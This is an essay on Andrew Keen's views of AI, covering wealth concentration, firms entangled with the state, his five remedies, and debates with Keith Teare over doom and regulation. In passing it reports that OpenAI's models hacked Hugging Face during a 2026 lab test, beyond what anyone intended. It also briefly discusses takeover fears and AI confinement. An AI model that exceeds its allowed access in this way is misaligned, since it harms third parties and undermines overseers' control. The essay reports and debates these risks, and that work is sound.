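Teare answers worries about wealth by saying that the gains will spread. In the February 2025 episode he said that GDP and social good rise together, and contrasted American GDP of $85,000 a head with Europe's $35,000. By November he was predicting that "everyone will win" from AI, which he thought might add $26 trillion to GDP by 2035. These figures can't show whether the gains will spread, because GDP per head rises by the same amount whether everyone earns a little more or one man earns the whole increase. Keen replied in 2025 that without concrete ways to redistribute the wealth from AI, abundance would probably benefit "the few who own the technology".

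Teare partly concedes this. In the same episode he said that human choices would decide between a feudal system and general prosperity, although Keen has also reported him as saying that the technology will inevitably benefit humanity. General prosperity would make Keen's forecast of mass hardship wrong, and a wide spread of wealth might leave fewer people rich enough to dominate an election. But it wouldn't give citizens control over AI, because a country could share the income from AI generously and still leave every important decision about it to three or four founders.

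### Enstatification

By the autumn of 2025 Keen was more concerned about companies becoming entangled with the state than about them becoming more powerful than it. In October he compared OpenAI to the banks the American government rescued in 2008. He argued that Altman was placing the company at the centre of so many deals that its collapse would threaten the whole economy, and that the public would pay for the bust while investors kept the gains from the boom.

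In November, when Keen coined the word "enstatification", the notes cited competition with China as another reason Washington couldn't let OpenAI fail. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had denied that the company was protected from failure. The same notes present the Trump administration's investment in the chipmaker Intel as part of a broader move towards state capitalism. The October notes describe OpenAI's version as "industrial policy by private contract", in which the state helps large companies make deals with each other and benefits later through taxes and ownership stakes.

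Citizens find it especially hard to check power that a company and a government share, because the government is supposed to do much of the checking. Officials who need OpenAI to stay ahead of China have a reason to go easy on it, and if the state owns shares, as some now propose, it may lose money by enforcing its own laws. An administration could also favour companies that help it win elections. Keen states the risk of a bailout clearly but leaves the reader to infer these other points. He bases his forecast of a bailout on the 2008 precedent and OpenAI's importance, and gives no evidence of an actual guarantee.

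The American government can also constrain these firms. Keen reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told OpenAI and Anthropic that it had to approve the buyers of their most advanced models. This counts against Keen's remark about trillionaires eclipsing nation-states and supports Watling's view that Washington could break the AI companies if it chose.

Keen called the arrangement "supposedly 'voluntary'", and informal arrangements give legislators and courts less to examine than a statute would. A president could also use the approvals to reward friendly companies and punish hostile ones. Teare doubts that government can keep up with AI at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a lab test. Teare pointed out that OpenAI caught, stopped and reported the incident faster than any regulator could have. He used this to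 argue against relying on regulators, but it leaves the public relying on OpenAI to report its own failures.

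## What Keen would do, and how he differs from optimists and doomers

Keen's one book about solutions, *How to Fix the Future*, came out in February 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT. He designed its remedies for the internet of Google and Facebook, so applying them to generative AI takes some inference. The remedies work better against concentrated power than against falsehood.

### Five old tools

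In Literary Hub's *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?*, the journalist Noam Cohen asked Keen why he had switched from diagnosing problems to proposing solutions. Keen admitted that the reason was partly commercial, since the market for attacks on Big Tech was nearly saturated. The book's central idea is human agency, by which he means people's ability to shape their own history. He calls this "More's Law", after Thomas More, who wrote *Utopia*, and contrasts it with Moore's Law, the prediction that computing power will double every eighteen months.

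Keen told Cohen that people have always had five tools for taking agency back from robber barons: regulation, competitive innovation, education, worker and consumer choice, and social responsibility. Kirkus Reviews (2017) gives nearly the same list, but calls the last tool "civic responsibility" and doesn't mention workers. Keen thinks the tools work only in combination, and that no new technology, including AI, can restore agency by itself.

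Keen argues from history. The examples in his book, which Roberts (2018) describes in *How to Take the Internet Back From the Tech Companies*, include mills that ran on child labour, slaughterhouses that sold tainted meat and the lethal American cars of the mid-twentieth century. Public pressure and better engineering eventually curbed all of these harms. Keen acknowledges that this was neither quick nor peaceful. He told Cohen that industrialisation brought violent labour unrest even to Britain and America, and he blames it for fascism in Germany and communism in Russia. This makes the parallel less comforting, because a democracy could collapse before the reforms arrive.

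Keen went to Estonia and Singapore for present-day examples, as small countries that he thought were freer to experiment. Estonia's government holds extensive digital records on its citizens, but citizens can see how it uses their data, which Keen calls a new social contract. In Singapore he studied the government's "smart nation" programme. Roberts noticed that Keen liked Singapore rather less than Estonia, and two years later Keen used it as a warning. In *Against Technocracy*, Keen (2020) attacked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for holding up Singapore's skyscrapers as a model for American cities. Keen saw this as a wish for a one-party state run on spreadsheets, where democracy becomes "an afterthought".

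He didn't say he had changed his mind, and someone can admire Singapore's digital services without wanting its politics. But the essay points to a gap in the book, because a government can earn trust by being competent even if its citizens have little chance of removing it. Estonia suits Keen's purpose better, since Estonians can vote their government out. However, Estonia's transparency rules cover the state's records, not the conduct of a company like OpenAI.

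### What the tools could do about AI

Keen thought regulation was the tool that had achieved the most by 2018. He pointed to Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, who was pursuing Apple and Facebook. Regulation is also the best answer to the power problem, because a competition authority can block a merger without the company's consent.

It does less to protect the truth. A law can require labels on AI-generated political ads, but the March deepfake of James Talarico already had one, and people who ignore the law won't add them. Where labels are common, an unlabelled fake may look more believable. Giving officials broad powers to punish falsehood would be riskier, because officials can also be candidates, as Ken Paxton was when his campaign released "King James" while he was attorney general of Texas.

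Competitive innovation mostly limits what companies can charge. In 2018, Keen was encouraged by German start-ups that sold privacy as a feature and by engineers who hoped to "re-decentralize" the internet. By late 2024, though, he doubted that AI would decentralise much. An AI company could similarly compete on reliability, which might help the people who chose its product, but the same competition also makes convincing fakes cheaper to produce.

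The comparison with cars doesn't hold for consumer choice. Drivers had a strong reason to demand safer cars because unsafe ones were killing them. A campaign that buys a deepfake has no such reason, because the harm falls on its opponent and the voters, who aren't the customers. Workers have more leverage, at least for now. Keen was hopeful in 2018 about Uber drivers demanding legal protection, and AI companies depend on engineers who could refuse to build something. But he also forecasts that tens of millions of people will lose their jobs to AI, and workers can't threaten a company with a strike if it no longer needs them.

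Social responsibility depends on the powerful restraining themselves. According to Kirkus Reviews, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price tells Keen that venture capitalists should apply moral criteria to their AI investments. Firms that take this seriously might stop their models from imitating politicians, which would help protect the truth. But voluntary restraint does almost nothing to limit their power, because they can abandon it.

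Keen expected education to be the most important remedy in the long run. He favours Waldorf and Montessori schools because they nurture agency. Roberts dismissed the chapter as filler, which seems harsh, because citizens who can judge a source are an obvious defence against falsehood. But education is slow, and a child who started school when the book appeared will be finishing around 2030, when Keen expects the employment crisis to arrive. A guaranteed minimum income is more relevant to that crisis. Keen welcomed the growing discussion of one but didn't include it among the five tools.

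*Against Technocracy* comes closer to dealing with truth and power together. Keen wrote it during the pandemic, which had already affected the jobs of 36,000 Americans in the news business while millions watched "Plandemic", a video that blamed the virus on a global elite. Amazon and Google were supplying American states with computer systems to handle unemployment claims. A government that can't pay benefits without a company's software will find it hard to discipline that company, a mechanism that *The Internet Is Not the Answer* lacked. Keen called for a rebuilt American state and a new media to protect truth, but he didn't say who would pay for the new media, which was the problem he had identified in 2007.

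### Is the fear manufactured?

"Doomers" is the usual, mostly unfriendly name for people who think AI may well wipe out humanity. In *How to Fix the Future*, Keen places himself among "the maybes", whom he describes as "realists and reformers rather than utopians or dystopians", though he has since also counted himself among the "traditional tech naysayers".

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks that much of the alarm comes from an orchestrated "Panic Campaign", driven by doomers such as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Teare took this seriously enough to devote his newsletter to it. Keen was "not so sure", but after Weiss-Blatt joined the conversation he admitted that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd". Her argument deserves about that much credit, because a warning isn't necessarily false when people have organised to spread it.

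Teare has a commercial version of the same theory. He says that whenever a big technological change is ambiguous, somebody builds a business on the doubt, and he cites nuclear power and climate change. Climate change is an awkward example for him because the planet is warming, even though many people earn a living by warning about it.

Keen accepts that AI companies have selfish reasons for talking about danger. He agreed with Teare that Dario Amodei wants to have his cake and eat it, and called Amodei, Altman and Musk "fellow adolescents", though he held out some hope that Amodei would grow up. His old opponent Jeff Jarvis is now at least as critical of these companies. In *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, Jarvis (2026) argues that the real doomers are the people who build AI, who say it could destroy humanity and conclude that they should control it. Keen similarly complained that Anthropic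 and OpenAI were backing the kill-switch bill to protect their market position.

Keen does not infer from the companies' cynicism that their products are safe. When Teare declared in 2026 that AI is not dangerous, Keen replied in *Just Say It Out Loud* that he was "certainly not so sure" and invited listeners to repeat Teare's claim as if they were in a Silicon Valley seminary.

### A public stake

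Teare argued that the warnings had backfired by June 2026. He said that Amodei and Altman had spent more than a year crying wolf so that regulation would keep competitors out, and that the government had responded by demanding the right to approve who could buy their best models. Keen titled the episode *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, which was Teare's verdict.

Keen was more interested in a rumour, which he attributed to David Sacks, that OpenAI had offered the government a 50% stake in a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Keen didn't say what the fund would own, so the stake wouldn't necessarily amount to half of OpenAI. He wrote that the offer, if true, "would change everything", and noted that the idea appealed to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders as well as to Altman. He concluded that payback perhaps wasn't always so bad, at least when it came to public investment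 in AI.

This is mild approval of an unconfirmed proposal, but it goes beyond the five tools he recommended in 2018, which don't include public ownership. A fund could pay out some of AI's profits to people who had lost their jobs. Any control it gave citizens would depend on whether the stake came with votes and who cast them. The fund would also give the government a financial reason to protect the companies it regulates, which is the risk in enstatification. Teare also wants a fund, on the Norwegian model, but as an alternative to nationalisation.

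### Human misuse and machines that act alone

Teare defended his optimism at greater length in spring 2026, when Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, came on the programme to question him. In *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*, Keen lists the five dangers Rauch raised: lost jobs, political upheaval, damage to mental health and thinking, malicious users, and an AI that becomes conscious, sets its own agenda and kills everyone.

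On the last of these, Teare said that a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, only calculates which words tend to go together and produces its answer one word at a time. He sees it as a very big, very fast calculator with no awareness or plan. Rauch replied that neurons are dumb too, yet minds emerge from them. Teare then argued that AI sits in a prison whose doors humans control, so it can't send email unless someone gives it access.

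Rauch's reply is good because simple parts can combine to behave in complicated ways. An AI also doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, since it could do great harm while carrying out an ordinary task. The prison argument is stronger, but it assumes that people know which doors they have opened. That July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a lab test, and presumably nobody at OpenAI had meant to let them.

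Teare conceded that AI would seriously disrupt employment in the short term, and that legal, accounting and junior consulting work was already disappearing. He and Rauch agreed that people might handle the technology irresponsibly. Keen teased them both and didn't declare a winner.

His own remarks about machine minds are inconsistent. Singapore Management University's *Fixing the future* (2018) quotes him as saying that an algorithm has no agency and "can't think for itself", which is almost exactly Teare's position. But eight years later, in *Is That Really a Flying Saucer?*, Keen (2026) suggested to the critic Adam Kirsch that aliens may already have arrived, in the form of the AI humans have built. They were discussing a book about UFOs, so it would be a mistake to treat this as a considered theory.

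Keen's main disagreement with Teare is about politics. Teare says the danger lies in what people do with AI. Keen could accept that and still worry, because founders and presidents are people. "Misuse" suggests fraud, propaganda, or other uses that the makers of AI would forbid. But a company can become indispensable to the government and then help write its own regulations without misusing anything, and perhaps without breaking any law.

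Keen differs from the doomers over remedies as well as fears. Someone who mainly fears a runaway machine might prefer one careful laboratory to ten careless ones, and would probably welcome a kill switch. Keen thinks a single dominant laboratory is the danger, and he saw the kill-switch bill as a way to entrench the leading firms. The two worries can still support each other, because if a laboratory's judgement about safety could affect everybody's survival, that is another reason for the public to have some say over it.

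Keen has known about the extinction argument for years. Roberts reports that *How to Fix the Future* recounts how an explosion in AI could soon "snuff out humanity". AI researchers were giving the same warning about their own work by 18 September 2026, when the radio programme On the Media broadcast *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. It is unclear what Keen made of those warnings or of calls for a pause. He discusses AI in his notes of 8 September and 7 November without mentioning either, but those notes were about aliens and spirits, and he usually covers technology news in his weekly conversations with Teare.

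Older evidence doesn't settle whether Keen supports a pause in AI development. The notes to episode 1405 mention the "absurdity" of trying to pause generative AI, but their hopeful description of a future in which nobody has to work sounds much more like Teare than Keen. Another guest, Douglas Rushkoff, argued for slowing AI down, but that doesn't show that Keen agrees.

### Rule by a perfect machine

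Bruce Schneier argued that government by AI would be a dystopia even if the AI worked flawlessly and nobody misused it, because citizens would no longer control their own future. His examples were climate policy and the money supply.

Keen (2025) ended his introduction to Schneier with "Trust the Godfather of Security on this one", which looks like an endorsement, but the next sentence is about AI turning out to be less revolutionary than its critics and supporters promise. *Against Technocracy* provides better evidence. In it, Keen accuses technocrats from Jeremy Bentham to Elon Musk of wanting to replace the "all-too-human messiness of politics" with gleaming skyscrapers. That is nearly Schneier's point, made five years earlier, so it's reasonable to infer that Keen agrees with him.

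But it fits poorly with what Keen said at the National Press Club in 2010, that the purpose of representative democracy was to find capable people to make wise decisions for everyone else. If wise decisions were all that mattered, a perfect AI would do the job better than any senator. To reject that conclusion, Keen has to value something else about elections, such as voters' power to remove a senator.

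### Keen's own use of AI

In a February 2025 episode, Keen (2025) told Teare that he was using AI "more and more to summarize these conversations" and didn't need a large editorial staff. He has also published a 100-word summary by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and told readers Claude had written it.

This doesn't make him a hypocrite, since a person can use a technology and still want safeguards on it. But he is making the trade he described in *The Cult of the Amateur*, using cheap content in place of trained editors' work, although he didn't say that he had let anyone go. His argument about gatekeepers was always partly about accountability, and on that point he has been consistent, because listeners know whose programme it is and whom to blame for a bad summary. In the February 2025 transcript, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek repeatedly appears as "DeepSea", an error that a copy editor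 would probably have caught.
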